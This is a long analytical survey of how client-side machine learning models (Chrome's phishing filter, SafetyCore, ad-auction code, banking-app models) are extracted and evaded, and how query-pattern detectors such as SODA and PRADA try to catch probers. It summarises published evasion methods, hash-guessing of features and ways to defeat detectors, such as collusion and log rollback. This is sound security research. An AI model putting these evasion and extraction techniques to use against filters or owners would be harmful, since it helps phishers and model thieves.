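*Evaluating Google's Protected Audience Protocol* (2024) describes how the two companies' programs run in separate, isolated parts of the browser. The isolation was meant to protect the user's browsing history from the companies, but it did not protect the companies' code from the user. Thomson's analysis assumes that an adversary can obtain and run his own browser. A competitor could do the same, fetch the bank's code and read it. If the code bids four dollars per thousand views in the first three days after a visit, one dollar after that, and nothing once the ad has won five times, the competitor learns all three amounts and both cut-offs. Bidders could read the seller's code in the same way and find out how the seller ranks them.

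The advertising industry noticed the problem. In *Securely Propagating Auction Signals*, a post on the proposal's public issue tracker, a developer using the name jeffkaufman discussed the data that a seller's server sends to the browser for the auction, such as the estimated chance that a user will see the ad space. These numbers come from "complex proprietary models", and he wanted to hide them from other scripts on the page, though he conceded that his fix wouldn't stop anyone from inspecting them by hand. A wiki page by Prebid, an industry group that makes auction software, records a different worry, that Google's own ad-buying business would be able to see its competitors' bidding strategies through Google's browser.

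Bidders could keep their models out of the browser by sending only scores. *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025), a dataset paper from the advertising company Criteo, describes a system in which one server computes a score from the user's history, another computes a score from the page, and the browser only combines them. Criteo presents the dataset as a resource for designing private advertising systems. It treats this split as a constraint, because separate scores limit which interactions between features the bidding model can learn, but the split also has the side effect of hiding the models. A prober would see the scores for his own browsing and the formula that combines them, and would need a new request to the company's servers for each further score.

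### Auctions on trusted servers

Google also designed a version in which the auction ran on a cloud server, inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor. Google supplied the software, and the advertising companies were to set up and manage the servers. The user's device kept the interest groups and sent them in encrypted form. Google's *Bidding and Auction services* explains that the bidding and scoring code ran on the server. The device received only the result.

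*Bidding and Auction Services*, by the Google engineers Kocoj and Hamilton (2024), listed the confidentiality of advertisers' code and data among the benefits of Google's design. By changing his interest groups and seeing which ad won, an outsider would have had the same access as someone probing a server that returns only a label. The seller's ordinary ad server could have counted the requests, since it received each one first. The advertiser's own code could not have recorded suspicious queries, because it ran in isolation and could not log anything or access the disk or network. Google wanted this restriction to protect users' data.

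### The removal of Protected Audience

Few advertisers depended on either version. After Google decided to keep third-party cookies in Chrome, they had little reason to use a more complicated replacement. In October 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google would retire the system, citing low adoption. The next month, the Chrome team's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Jensen, 2025) reported that requests to store interest groups had fallen almost 100-fold and that almost none of the remaining auctions had a winner. The team also planned to shut down the trusted-server version.

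For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026), Grib, Verna and colleagues used a crawler to visit the 10,000 most popular websites every week. In late June 2025, Protected Audience was active on about 8% of the sites where the crawler could accept cookies. By early January 2026 the share was close to zero, and much of the decline came before Google's announcement.

Google listed the removal in the release notes for *Chrome 153* (2026), which came out in September. By 18 November 2026, Google's status page showed the system as removed from Chrome and due to be phased out on Android. Advertisers who tried it have gone back to auctions in which they send a bid but not the code that produced it.

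## Classification rules recovered from shipped models

Adobe keeps its trained models on its own servers, but many app developers ship theirs to the phone. Atrey and colleagues assume that a black-box prober can only send queries. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on how well developers protect their model files and how much effort a prober will put into one app.

### How many apps leave the model readable

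*Mind Your Weight(s)*, now several years old, found that 41% of apps with on-device models left them unprotected. In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the same detection tool on about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. The tool extracted 48.81% of all the models and 33.83% of the distinct ones in readable form. Tsiatsikas and colleagues later wrote that the study had extracted all 16,500, about twice the correct number.

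The two percentages differ because apps share the readable models more widely. On these figures, a readable model appears in about eight packages on average and a protected one in about four. A model found in many apps is probably a general-purpose one, such as a face detector, with no single company's secrets in it. The lower percentage is therefore the better guide for a pricing model, though the study didn't separately count models that make business decisions.

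Nayan and colleagues suspect that many developers leave their models readable because most of the available protection tools work only with one vendor's products or one machine learning framework. Slow decryption doesn't explain it, since they decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone.

Nayan and colleagues also tried to copy encrypted models from memory, where the app has to decrypt them. Their tool could handle the formats of only 27 of the distinct encrypted models. They tried ten of these, chosen at random, and extracted no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool, and others never started the model. Some required a phone number from a particular country, and the banking apps required a local bank account. These obstacles matter to a researcher with thousands of apps to test, but a competitor who cares about one bank can open an account there.

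The two reviews from 2026 give different impressions of how hard these attacks are. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that makes an app's own code run the model on inputs the attacker chooses, without extracting the model. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on the model file among the more practical ones, because the attacker already has the file on his own phone and can study it there. But they call model stealing "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption or frameworks.

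The prober can simply open the file for roughly one in three distinct models. For the others, his chances depend on how much effort he is willing to put into that one app.

### The rules in Chrome's phishing filter

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or shop to collect passwords. Google's Chrome browser compares each address with a list of known phishing sites, but new sites appear faster than the list grows, so Chrome also runs a classifier on the user's computer. In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered this classifier in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*. They had the source code of Chromium, Chrome's open-source version, and could watch the program run on their own machine.

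The filter was a logistic regression with 2,130 scoring rules. It computed

L = W_1 + Σ_i W_i · Π_j V_ij, for i from 2 to 2,130,

score = e^L / (1 + e^L).

W_1 is a constant. Every other rule has a weight W_i and one to four features, whose values V_ij the browser multiplies together. Most features are yes-or-no properties with the value 1 or 0, so a rule with three of them adds its weight only if the page has all three. Four features are fractions, such as the share of a page's links that lead to other sites. Chrome blocked the page if the score reached 0.5, which happens when L reaches 0.

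The weights show how much each rule matters. One rule had a single feature and a weight of 2.52, so having that feature multiplied a page's odds of being phishing by about 12. Another rule had two features and a weight of −1.27, so having both multiplied the odds by about 0.28.

Liang and colleagues read all the weights from the browser's memory. The rules used 1,009 different features, which came from the page's address, its structure (for example, whether it has a password box) and its words. Many features appeared in several rules. Google had stored only hashes of the features, so anyone could see that a certain feature added 2.52 to L, but not what the feature was.

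### Why hashing the features failed

These hashes had the same weakness as Eppo's. A phishing filter's features have to be things that occur on web pages, and web pages are public, so Liang and colleagues could hash likely candidates and look for matches:

| Kind of feature | Hashed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed properties, named in the public source code | 14 | 14 (100%) |
| Parts of web addresses | 563 | 426 (75.7%) |
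| Words and phrases | 432 | 375 (86.8%) |
| All | 1,009 | 815 (80.8%) |

The whole search took about a day of computing. One step tested some 8,000 top-level domains, the endings such as ".com", and found 69 features in about five minutes. The search did not break the hash function, SHA-256. The researchers argue that longer phrases would have added little protection, because only a limited number of the possible five-word sequences occur on web pages, and anyone can collect them.

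With these features, the researchers could read 1,807 of the rules (84.8%) in full and another 196 in part. They could not read the remaining 127 at all. They had somewhat less success with the strongest rules, fully recovering 66 of the 100 with the largest positive weights.

Liang and colleagues got past the filter without recovering all of its rules. They altered 100 recent phishing pages according to what they had learnt, and all 100 passed in the latest version of Chrome. The changes to a page imitating Chase Bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, and L from about 6.6 to −1.0. The altered pages still displayed properly, although Google's developers had expected that a phisher couldn't get past the filter without making a page less useful or less like the original.

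Passing a filter takes far less knowledge than copying it, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers had already shown.

### An image model in place of readable rules

Liang and colleagues recommended replacing the readable rules with a deep neural network. They argued that because the network would have millions of weights spread over many layers, an attacker with the entire model still couldn't work out what effect a given change to a page would have.

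Google later added such a network next to the old filter, and Miao, Feng and colleagues tested it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). Chrome takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224, and passes it to a network with 55 hidden layers. The network returns 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for kinds of phishing, each with its own threshold. The researchers copied the 3.05-megabyte model from the browser's memory in case the version on disk was out of date.

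Nobody could list the network's rules as Liang and colleagues had listed the regression's. Google had hashed the names of the 19 outputs, and Miao and colleagues could only infer from the scores of real phishing pages that the 18 categories may stand for often-imitated companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Netflix.

The researchers collected 135 real phishing pages that the phishing-detection network caught, then altered them in ways that ordinary users would hardly notice. All 135 altered pages evaded detection. The researchers ran this test on a local server, using a copy of Chromium modified to classify local pages. They also report that simple defences made the network detect most of the altered pages again.

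Liang and colleagues were right that people can't read such a network, but an attacker who has the weights can compute how each pixel affects each score, as in model inversion. Hashing the output names doesn't interfere with that calculation.

### The filter in ordinary use

*Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) followed Chrome's filter for three years, up to April 2023, and measured how well it caught phishing pages that nobody had altered to defeat it. In May 2020, the researchers opened 300 known phishing pages. Chrome failed to score 34% of them, often because the model had not loaded, and flagged 14% of the rest, or about 28 pages. In another sample of 100 pages from the same month, the filter missed 96%.

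In the tests by Miao and colleagues, the old regression flagged only 20 of the 135 pages. A phisher who knew nothing about the scoring rules would usually have got past that part of the filter too, which makes the successful attacks on the filter look less impressive.

Pourmohamad and colleagues also measured whether the filter helped Google discover new phishing sites, since Chrome reports suspicious pages to Google's servers. They built harmless imitations of phishing sites and visited them in Chrome. In May 2020, Google added to its list one of 175 sites that they hadn't reported themselves. In April 2023, after they told Google about the problem, it listed 10% of the plain imitations of login pages within an hour and 51% within seven days. It still listed none of the 70 sites without a login form, and only four of 70 that hid their content from Google's scanners.

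The study also shows that knowledge of such a model can quickly go out of date. Until September 2020, the threshold of 0.5 was fixed in the browser's code. After that, Google's server sent it with each new model, and it changed to about 0.9, then 0.2, then back to 0.5. The range of the scores also changed between models, so knowing an old threshold helps little with a new version. Anyone who wants the current rule has to extract it again after each update, which takes little work once the tools are written. Some knowledge lasts longer. Miao and colleagues found that the method from 2016 still worked against the regression in 2023.

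### What probing added to the SafetyCore file

Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that checks pictures for nudity and other sensitive content, in November 2024. Google Messages uses it to blur such pictures and show a warning, and the pictures never leave the phone. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) examined the service on a Pixel 6 and found the model unencrypted among the service's files, in a standard format.

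Its weights had been stored as whole numbers of eight bits to save space. This rounding hides very little, because the file must also contain the two constants that turn each whole number Q back into an approximate weight R:

R = S · (Q − Z).

In Miao and colleagues' example from Chrome's network, the scale S is 0.007874 and the zero point Z is 128, so a stored 255 represents 0.999998. Guyomard and colleagues rebuilt the SafetyCore network in this way and found no significant difference in behaviour between it and the original.

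The researchers read the form of the rule from the model file. The input was a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The model had four outputs, and its last step turned each into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a picture could belong to several categories at once. The file didn't show which numbers the phone would treat as a warning, so the researchers probed the model with explicit and ordinary pictures. Explicit pictures pushed some of the outputs above 0.5, while ordinary ones left all four below it.

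A simple comparison was enough here because the researchers had a good idea of what the model was for and could find examples of both kinds. It gave them a working threshold but not the full rule, since they don't say what each of the four outputs stands for. They also tried model inversion, which had worked quickly on Atrey and colleagues' network but failed on SafetyCore. They attribute the failure to the variety of pictures within each category and the overlap between categories.

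They then altered three harmless pictures so slightly that people would not notice and sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three. They write that the same method lets explicit pictures through, but for ethical reasons they didn't show this. Three harmless pictures wrongly blurred are too little evidence for their conclusion that an attacker can "fully bypass" the filter with any picture. All Android devices share the model, so a picture misclassified on one phone should be misclassified on any other with the same version, though perhaps not on one with the next version.

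Researchers have paid little attention to protecting phone models against such pictures. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that present attacks and 44 that present defences. About a third of the attack papers deal with altered inputs, but none of the defence papers do. Half of the defence papers are about model theft.

### What the file gives that queries do not

For the invented bank's small rule, an ordinary file saves the prober a few hundred queries. For a larger model, it offers much more:

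| Question | Queries alone | Model file |
|---|---|---|
| How many outputs are there? | Never certain | Exact number |
| Which features count? | Only those that changed a label in some test | Complete list, perhaps hashed |
| What are the weights and thresholds? | Approximate, at most one bit per yes-or-no answer | Exact, or slightly rounded |
| Are there rare exceptions? | Easily missed | Included |
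| What do the outputs mean? | Inferred from what the app does | Often missing |
| What else does the app check? | Partly visible in the result | Missing |

Chrome's phishing filter has 2,130 weights. A prober who sees only whether Chrome blocks a page learns at most one bit per page. Learning each weight to about one part in a thousand, or ten bits, would therefore take at least 21,300 pages, even if the prober already knew all the features. Liang and colleagues got the exact weights by reading them from memory.

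The gap is even wider for neural networks. Copying even a small one from its labels takes billions of queries, whereas Miao and colleagues obtained a network with 55 hidden layers by finding where the browser loads it.

Even a hashed list of features lets a prober check his guesses, since a matching hash confirms that the model uses a word, whatever its weight. Without the list, he can detect a word only if adding or removing it moves some page across the threshold, so he will overlook words with small weights. He can also tell from the list how much he has missed. Liang and colleagues could report that 127 rules remained hidden, but queries alone wouldn't have revealed the total number of rules.

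Having the model file helps someone recover the whole rule much more than it helps someone get a particular input accepted. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers converted models from real apps into a form that lets a computer calculate the effect of each input value. Attacks with this access succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. These rates measure how often altered inputs fooled the model, not how often attackers recovered its rules. Black-box attacks can also succeed far more often than 10.23%. The same review describes GenDroid, which altered inputs to the Android malware detector Drebin using only the detector's answers and succeeded 99.12% of the time, with 77 queries on average.

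All of the detailed studies concern filters, whose makers worry about people getting past them. A pricing model's owner has more to fear from people reading its rules. The Chrome case suggests that hashing feature names would protect a bank's model even less, because names like "income", "utilisation" and "tenure" can be guessed in a few tries.

### Reading the code around the model

The last two rows of the table concern what lies mostly outside the model. According to Nayan and colleagues, someone who extracts a model may be unable to use it until they work out from the app's code what inputs it takes and what its outputs mean. The code can also change the result. Pourmohamad and colleagues found, for example, that Chrome doesn't classify pages in incognito mode or on a local list of safe sites. A bank's app might scale a customer's income before passing it to the model, or withhold the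 travel card from anyone who already has one. Finding such steps in finished programs has traditionally been slow work for specialists.

AI is making this kind of work much faster, at least for some programs. Hobbyists now use it to rebuild the source code of video games, a task that suits AI well because a program can automatically compare the rebuilt version with the original.

That doesn't show how often people use AI to extract models from apps. But the automatic check would also work on apps, since someone probing a bank's app can run the app and their reconstruction of its code on the same made-up customers and compare the offers. Model weights in a standard format don't need to be reconstructed this way, so AI would help mainly with the surrounding code and with custom formats or encryption.

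## Detecting a prober from the pattern of queries

A company that can't stop people from querying its model can still try to recognise a prober by his queries. A single query reveals little, since a made-up income of 52,000 dollars looks just like a real one, but fifty queries in a row form a pattern. If the model runs on a server, the company can search for such patterns across all its users, but if it runs on a phone, the company has to give the prober the detector along with the model.

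The simplest way to detect a prober is to count queries. In 2022, Atrey and colleagues suggested a model that degrades as the count rises, until it returns random noise. Honest customers who open the app often would also get random offers. In 2023, the group proposed SODA (Secure On-Device Application), a detector that also uses the content of the queries and the model's outputs.

### An autoencoder in front of the service model

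An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then approximately restores it. Its first half, the encoder f_e, turns the k features of a query into a shorter list of m numbers, the code. Its second half, the decoder f_d, turns the code back into k features. The company trains both halves on its own server to minimize the average squared difference between the original and restored features.

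In SODA, the service model, which picks the offer, takes only codes as input. The company trains it on codes, and on the phone every query passes through the encoder first.

An autoencoder can compress its input only by relying on regularities in the training data. If high earners at the invented bank tend to be long-standing customers, the autoencoder can store much of the information about income and tenure in a single number. When a prober makes up a customer with an income of 95,000 dollars and a tenure of two months, the autoencoder's output will differ noticeably from its input. A large difference suggests that the input is unlike the training data.

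### The three running signals

After each query x_t, the detector updates three signals. The first is the reconstruction error, a running total of the differences between the queries and their restored versions:

r_t = r_(t−1) + (1/k) · Σ_i (x_(t,i) − x̂_(t,i))², where x̂_t = f_d(f_e(x_t)).

The second is the query distance. The detector measures how far the new code lies from the code of every earlier query, takes the median, and adds it to a running total:

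d_t = d_(t−1) + median over i < t of ‖f_e(x_i) − f_e(x_t)‖.

The third is the entropy of the outputs, which measures how varied the labels have been. If p_c is the share of the answers so far that were class c, then

o_t = −Σ_c p_c log p_c.

The entropy is 0 when every answer has been the same. With six offers, it reaches its maximum of 2.58 bits when all six have come up equally often.

Atrey and colleagues expected a prober trying to see every output (goal A-1) to send very different queries and get varied answers. They expected a prober trying to vary an input without changing its class (goal A-2) to send nearly identical queries and get the same answer each time. In their tests, the random A-1 queries stood out mainly by their reconstruction error, which was far higher than for honest users. The slightly altered A-2 inputs had much smaller distances and much lower entropy.

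### One score and a band around it

The detector rescales each signal by the smallest and largest values found in the training data after the same number of queries, and adds the three up:

l_t = α·r_t + β·d_t + γ·o_t, with α + β + γ = 1.

The result is the leakage rate. In the main tests, each weight was 0.33. SODA raises an alarm if a user's rate differs from the training data's rate by more than 20% (δ = 0.2). If the training data have a rate of 0.50 after 50 queries, SODA flags any user whose rate is below 0.40 or above 0.60. The upper limit is meant to catch random probing, and the lower limit is meant to catch repeated small changes. The company chooses the penalty, and the prototype suspends the user temporarily.

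Because the score is a sum, a high value of one signal can offset a low value of another, so someone whose queries have some features of both attacks could score like an honest user. Checking each signal against its own limits would avoid this but would cause more false alarms.

When Atrey and colleagues removed the distance signal and weighted the other two equally, the small-change queries became easier to distinguish from honest use, and the random queries became harder to distinguish. The distance signal had therefore helped detect random probing, even though small distances are typical of the small-change attack.

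The width of the band is a bigger problem, because 20% isn't based on how much honest users differ from one another. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) set their threshold for server traffic more carefully in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. They compared batches of ordinary queries with each other 1,000 times and set the threshold at a high percentile of the results, so they could choose roughly how many false alarms to accept. With SODA, a company learns the false alarm rate only after it has chosen δ.

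### The log and the uploads

The detector needs a record of earlier queries. SODA stores their codes, the labels and the past values of the signals in encrypted files on the phone, next to the encrypted model. The prototype also attaches an authentication code, which exposes any change to the files. The app decrypts everything in memory, and Atrey and colleagues assume that the prober can't read that memory.

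A prober might try to start over by deleting the files or reinstalling the app, so SODA periodically uploads the files to the company, and the app can restore them. For apps that must work entirely offline, Atrey and colleagues suggest user log-ins and file monitoring instead. If the files disappear, the prototype stops answering and temporarily blocks the user.

The paper describes the user's data as still protected because the uploads contain codes, not raw queries. But the company also has the decoder, which turns codes back into features. In the paper's tests, the autoencoder's mean squared error was about 0.006 on features scaled from −1 to 1, so a typical restored value is off by about 0.08, or about 4,000 dollars on the invented bank's income scale. The bank would learn nearly as much about its customers as if they had sent their data to a server, which removes one of the main reasons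 for putting the model on the phone.

*On Device Security Agent to Mitigate Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Hari Bhaskar S, 2023) describes a similar agent that scores each request on the device and sends data to the cloud only with the user's permission, which a prober would presumably refuse.

### The published results

Atrey and colleagues simulated 100 probers who used the same random queries and small noise as in their earlier experiments. They used the activity and handwritten digit data to represent honest use. They compared SODA after 50 queries with a detector that guesses at random and with their own versions of two earlier detectors, PRADA and MagNet. The headline figure of 89% accuracy is for the logistic regression on the activity data.

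SODA's reported advantage over the other methods is 10% to 59%, but the smallest gap in the reported results is about 7 percentage points, between SODA and PRADA for the random forest on the activity data.

### Counting the people behind the percentages

An accuracy of 89% is hard to interpret without the number of honest users, which the paper doesn't state but which can be worked out from its published percentages. For the logistic regression on activities, SODA caught 95 of 100 probers, and 91.35% of its alarms were correct. It therefore raised 95 / 0.9135 = 104 alarms, nine of them false. The accuracy of 89.23% then fits only if there were 30 honest users, 21 of whom SODA didn't flag, since (95 + 21) / 130 = 89.23%. The same calculation works for the other rows, so the counts below are reconstructed and only the last column comes from the paper.

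| Data and service model | Probers caught, out of 100 | Honest users flagged | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, random forest | 90 | 10 of 30 | 84.62% |
| Activities, logistic regression | 95 | 9 of 30 | 89.23% |
| Activities, neural network | 94 | 9 of 30 | 88.46% |
| Digits, random forest | 86 | 0 of 175 | 94.91% |
| Digits, logistic regression | 78 | 0 of 175 | 92.00% |
| Digits, neural network | 82 | 0 of 175 | 93.45% |

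On the activity data, a detector that flagged everyone would be 76.9% accurate (100/130). SODA is more accurate, but it would suspend about three in ten honest users.

The 30 honest users match the 30 volunteers in the dataset. Of these, 21 had supplied the training data and should be easier for a detector to recognise as normal. The other nine were new to it, and SODA flagged nine or ten people. This may be a coincidence, and Atrey and colleagues report similar leakage rates for training data and honest users. But they don't say who was flagged. If it was mostly the new volunteers, the rate for new customers would be far above 30%.

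None of the 175 honest "users" in the digit test triggered a false alarm, but the standard version of that dataset isn't divided into users. They were probably batches of images from the same pool, which resemble each other much more than 175 people would. Even if they had been separate people, 0 out of 175 is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1.7%.

### Alarms when probers are rare

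The test had more than three probers for every honest user of the activity model, but a bank would have few probers. If one customer in 1,000 were a prober and the logistic regression performed as it did on the activity data, SODA would have a 95% chance of catching the prober. It would also flag 30% of the other 999 customers, or about 300 people, so only about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

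The 30% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only 30 people, but the true rate is unlikely to be below 15%, and even then only about 0.6% of the alarms would be correct. At 1.7%, the upper limit from the digits test, about 5% would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, SODA could flag no more than about one honest customer in 1,000, and samples of 30 or 175 users are too small to measure a rate that low.

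A bank might accept falsely flagging three customers in ten if the penalty were mild, such as having to log in again, but it could hardly suspend that many.

More queries might not clear an honest person. If her data differ from the training data, she adds reconstruction error every time she opens the app, so her score settles outside the band. The bank is most likely to suspend people whose kind of data was rare in its training set.

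### What normal use looks like

Atrey and colleagues built SODA for services that people use once or occasionally. A typical customer of the invented bank opens the app every few weeks with almost the same data and gets the cash-back card each time, so her codes lie close together and her entropy is 0. SODA associates this pattern with goal A-2.

With the shares assumed earlier, the bank's customers as a group have an entropy of about 2.29 bits, close to the 2.34 or so that uniform random probing gives. If the bank computed its baseline from a table with one row per customer, the entropy signal would make a prober look normal and an honest customer look suspicious. The bank has to compute the baseline from the histories of individual customers, which it may not have if it keeps their data on their phones. This difficulty doesn't appear in the activity data, because each volunteer performed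 all six activities.

In a service like this, the number of queries may be a better sign of probing than their content, since few honest people ask for a credit card offer 50 times. The evaluation compares scores after the same number of queries, which removes the most obvious difference between a customer and a prober. A limit of 20 offers a month would have stopped all 100 simulated probers before their 50th query and seldom affected anyone else. Atrey and colleagues call query limits naive and not always feasible, but they didn't include one in the comparison.

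Even a perfect alarm at the 50th query would come too late to hide most of the bank's six offers, because random queries have almost always revealed at least five of them by then. It would still interrupt someone using path-finding to rebuild the whole rule.

### The comparison with PRADA

PRADA, the detector of model theft mentioned earlier, relies on the fact that distances between random points roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For each new query, it finds the distance to the nearest stored query with the same label. It then runs the Shapiro–Wilk test on these distances, which gives a number W between 0 and 1. The less the distances resemble a bell curve, the lower W is, and PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold. Queries that a program generates at fixed distances from earlier ones produce spikes in the distribution of distances.

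*PRADA* reports that its detector caught two attacks on a digit-recognition model after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. It detected a third attack, which began with thousands of random queries, only at query 5,560. The right threshold depended on the application. With a traffic-sign model, a threshold strict enough to detect every attack caused many false alarms when the queries imitated a car approaching one sign after another.

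The version that Atrey and colleagues tested caught every prober but, by the same reconstruction, also flagged 28 or 29 of the 30 honest activity users and all 175 digit users. Two choices probably account for much of this. PRADA normally tests a user only after more than 100 queries, because the test is unreliable on small samples. With ten distances drawn from a perfect bell curve, W falls below 0.95 more than half the time. The original PRADA would have raised no alarm at 50 queries.

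Atrey and colleagues also fixed PRADA's threshold at 0.95, but they adjusted MagNet's until it flagged no honest user. *PRADA* recommends making the same adjustment for each new application. Doing so would have removed PRADA's false alarms, though PRADA might then have caught fewer probers.

*D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA suits attacks that mix genuine and synthetic inputs, and that the newer copying attacks don't produce the distances it detects. When Liu and colleagues ran PRADA in its original form on text queries to language models, it flagged 51.6% of the honest users' streams and 49.0% of the attackers', so its alarms didn't help tell the two groups apart.

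### The comparison with MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) is designed to protect image classifiers from pictures altered to fool them. It rejects any input that its autoencoder reconstructs badly, and replaces slightly suspicious inputs with their reconstructed versions. It checks each input separately and keeps no history.

In the comparison with SODA, MagNet flagged no honest users and caught exactly half of the probers on every dataset and service model. That would fit a detector that flags all random queries and none of the slightly altered ones, since noise of 0.01 hardly affects the reconstruction. MagNet's accuracy of 75% implies equal numbers of probers and honest cases, so its figures seem to come from a different mix of users than SODA's, and the accuracies aren't directly comparable.

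The tests against attackers who knew about MagNet are more relevant to a phone. Meng and Chen found that its performance "degraded sharply" once the attacker had its parameters, and that every picture designed with that knowledge got past the part that restores images. Choosing at random from several autoencoders raised the accuracy on such pictures from 0 to 80%, as long as the attacker couldn't predict the choice. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes later attacks that measured the size of an alteration differently and weakened MagNet even without knowledge of it.

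The comparison omitted VarDetect, an earlier monitor more similar to SODA. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the monitor, which uses a type of autoencoder to track the distribution of each user's queries over time. It raised an alarm for all three kinds of attack tested, and for attackers who knew about it in advance.

### What SODA costs

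Atrey and colleagues ran SODA on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small and cheap computer with one gigabyte of memory, using the activity data:

| Service model | Time per query | App size | Accuracy of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.09 s → 1.75 s | 40.5 MB → 61.5 MB | 92.5% → 90.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.09 s → 0.23 s | 36.8 MB → 58.6 MB | 96.1% → 92.9% |
| Neural network | 0.14 s → 0.29 s | 36.8 MB → 58.6 MB | 94.7% → 92.9% |

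The increase in size is the least serious drawback, because most of it comes from one general-purpose mathematics library that a better-optimised version could do without. The forest became faster because it works on short codes instead of 561 features. The detector takes 0.158 seconds, but it checks the previous query in the background, so users don't have to wait for it. This also means that a prober gets each answer before the detector has checked the query.

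The logistic regression's share of wrong answers nearly doubles, from 3.9% to 7.1%, though Atrey and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor. The autoencoder learns to restore its input, so it may lose information that the decision depends on. In the bank's case, it might compress tenure heavily, even though tenure determines who gets the fee waiver.

### Probers that the test left out

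The simulated A-2 probers only added noise and never searched for a threshold. A prober who searches by bisection starts with queries that are far apart and ends with queries that are close together, and the answers switch between two labels. The entropy of those labels can reach 1 bit, which is between the values for the altered inputs (0) and the random queries (about 2.3). Nobody knows how SODA would score this prober, although he is the one the bank has most reason to fear.

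The tests also did not include attackers who adapt to the detector. Realistic profiles, like those Tasumi and colleagues built from public statistics, resemble the training data by design and should raise the reconstruction error much less than uniform noise does. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that PRADA and similar detectors do well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail against attackers who mimic ordinary use. *PRADA* estimates that someone who knew the detector would need at least three to ten times as many additional queries to stay hidden. Those queries are a deterrent on a server that charges for each one, but on a phone they add only seconds.

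Imitation does have a price in information. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, applies a classical result from statistics: if observations are independent, the best test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

of them to detect an attacker, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and D measures how much each observation differs, on average, from honest use. For a rate of one in 1,000, the numerator is 6.9. To catch a prober within 50 queries, D has to be at least 0.14 per query. If he halves the difference, he gets 100 queries on average before he is caught, but at D = 0 his queries would be those of an ordinary customer, and he would see only what such a customer sees.

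A prober gains little just by querying slowly, because SODA's signals depend on the number of queries, not the time between them. If the log survives, 50 queries over a year score the same as 50 in a minute. Model updates make the log harder to keep, because a new encoder produces different codes and the distances between old and new codes are meaningless. The app must then convert the old log or start a new one.

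### Several probers working together

A detector on one phone receives only that phone's queries, so it can miss a group of people who divide the probing among themselves. A 95% chance of seeing the bank's fee waiver takes 299 random queries, which ten people can split at about 30 each. Atrey and colleagues leave colluding probers to future work, and *PRADA* acknowledges that enough separate clients can defeat its detector too.

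Companies that run models on servers face the same problem, but they can compare evidence across accounts, whereas an offline detector has no such evidence about other phones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes campaigns by three AI laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic traced the campaigns mainly through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. The accounts in one campaign also shared payment methods.

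Detecting a prober from queries alone is hard even for a server. In Khilar's tests on real chat traffic, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost none of the distributed campaigns. A monitor that compared groups of accounts caught the most obvious campaigns in most weeks. But it couldn't distinguish copying from innocent coordination, such as a customer testing a model from several accounts, and campaigns that grew slowly distorted its baseline for normal traffic. When colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, Khilar found no detector that was both accurate and free of excessive false alarms.

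SODA's operator could use the uploads to monitor many phones together. Liu and colleagues compared whole windows of 1,500 queries with earlier ordinary traffic and had a false alarm rate of 0.3%. When one query in ten came from an attacker, their method caught 94% of the windows. With windows of 100 queries, it caught about 5%, so the bank would have to pool queries from many customers.

The comparison traffic also has to be free of attackers' queries. When Liu and colleagues mixed such queries into it at a rate of 5%, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. A bank that updated its baseline for normal use from the uploaded logs would therefore have to identify the probers first and exclude their logs.

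*MalProtect* (2023), a detector for malware classifiers, keeps a single query history for all users because attackers can open more accounts. But *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that a shared history puts honest users' privacy at risk, since an outsider can learn something about other people's queries from how the detector reacts to his own. A bank's queries would contain its customers' financial details.

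### A detector on the prober's own phone

A user can't alter a query log kept on a server, but on his phone he can copy, delete or replace any file, even one he can't read. SODA's authentication code detects edits to the log, but an old copy also passes as authentic. To detect that a user has restored an old copy, the app has to compare it with a record outside his control, such as a counter on the company's server. Doing this before every answer would stop the model from working offline, but if the app does it only occasionally, a restored log can go unnoticed until the next check.

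A prober may also run the app on several devices or in software that imitates a phone. Log-ins link these copies only when they go online. When files are missing, the prototype blocks the user for a period, but this can also affect honest people who have restored a backup or replaced a broken phone.

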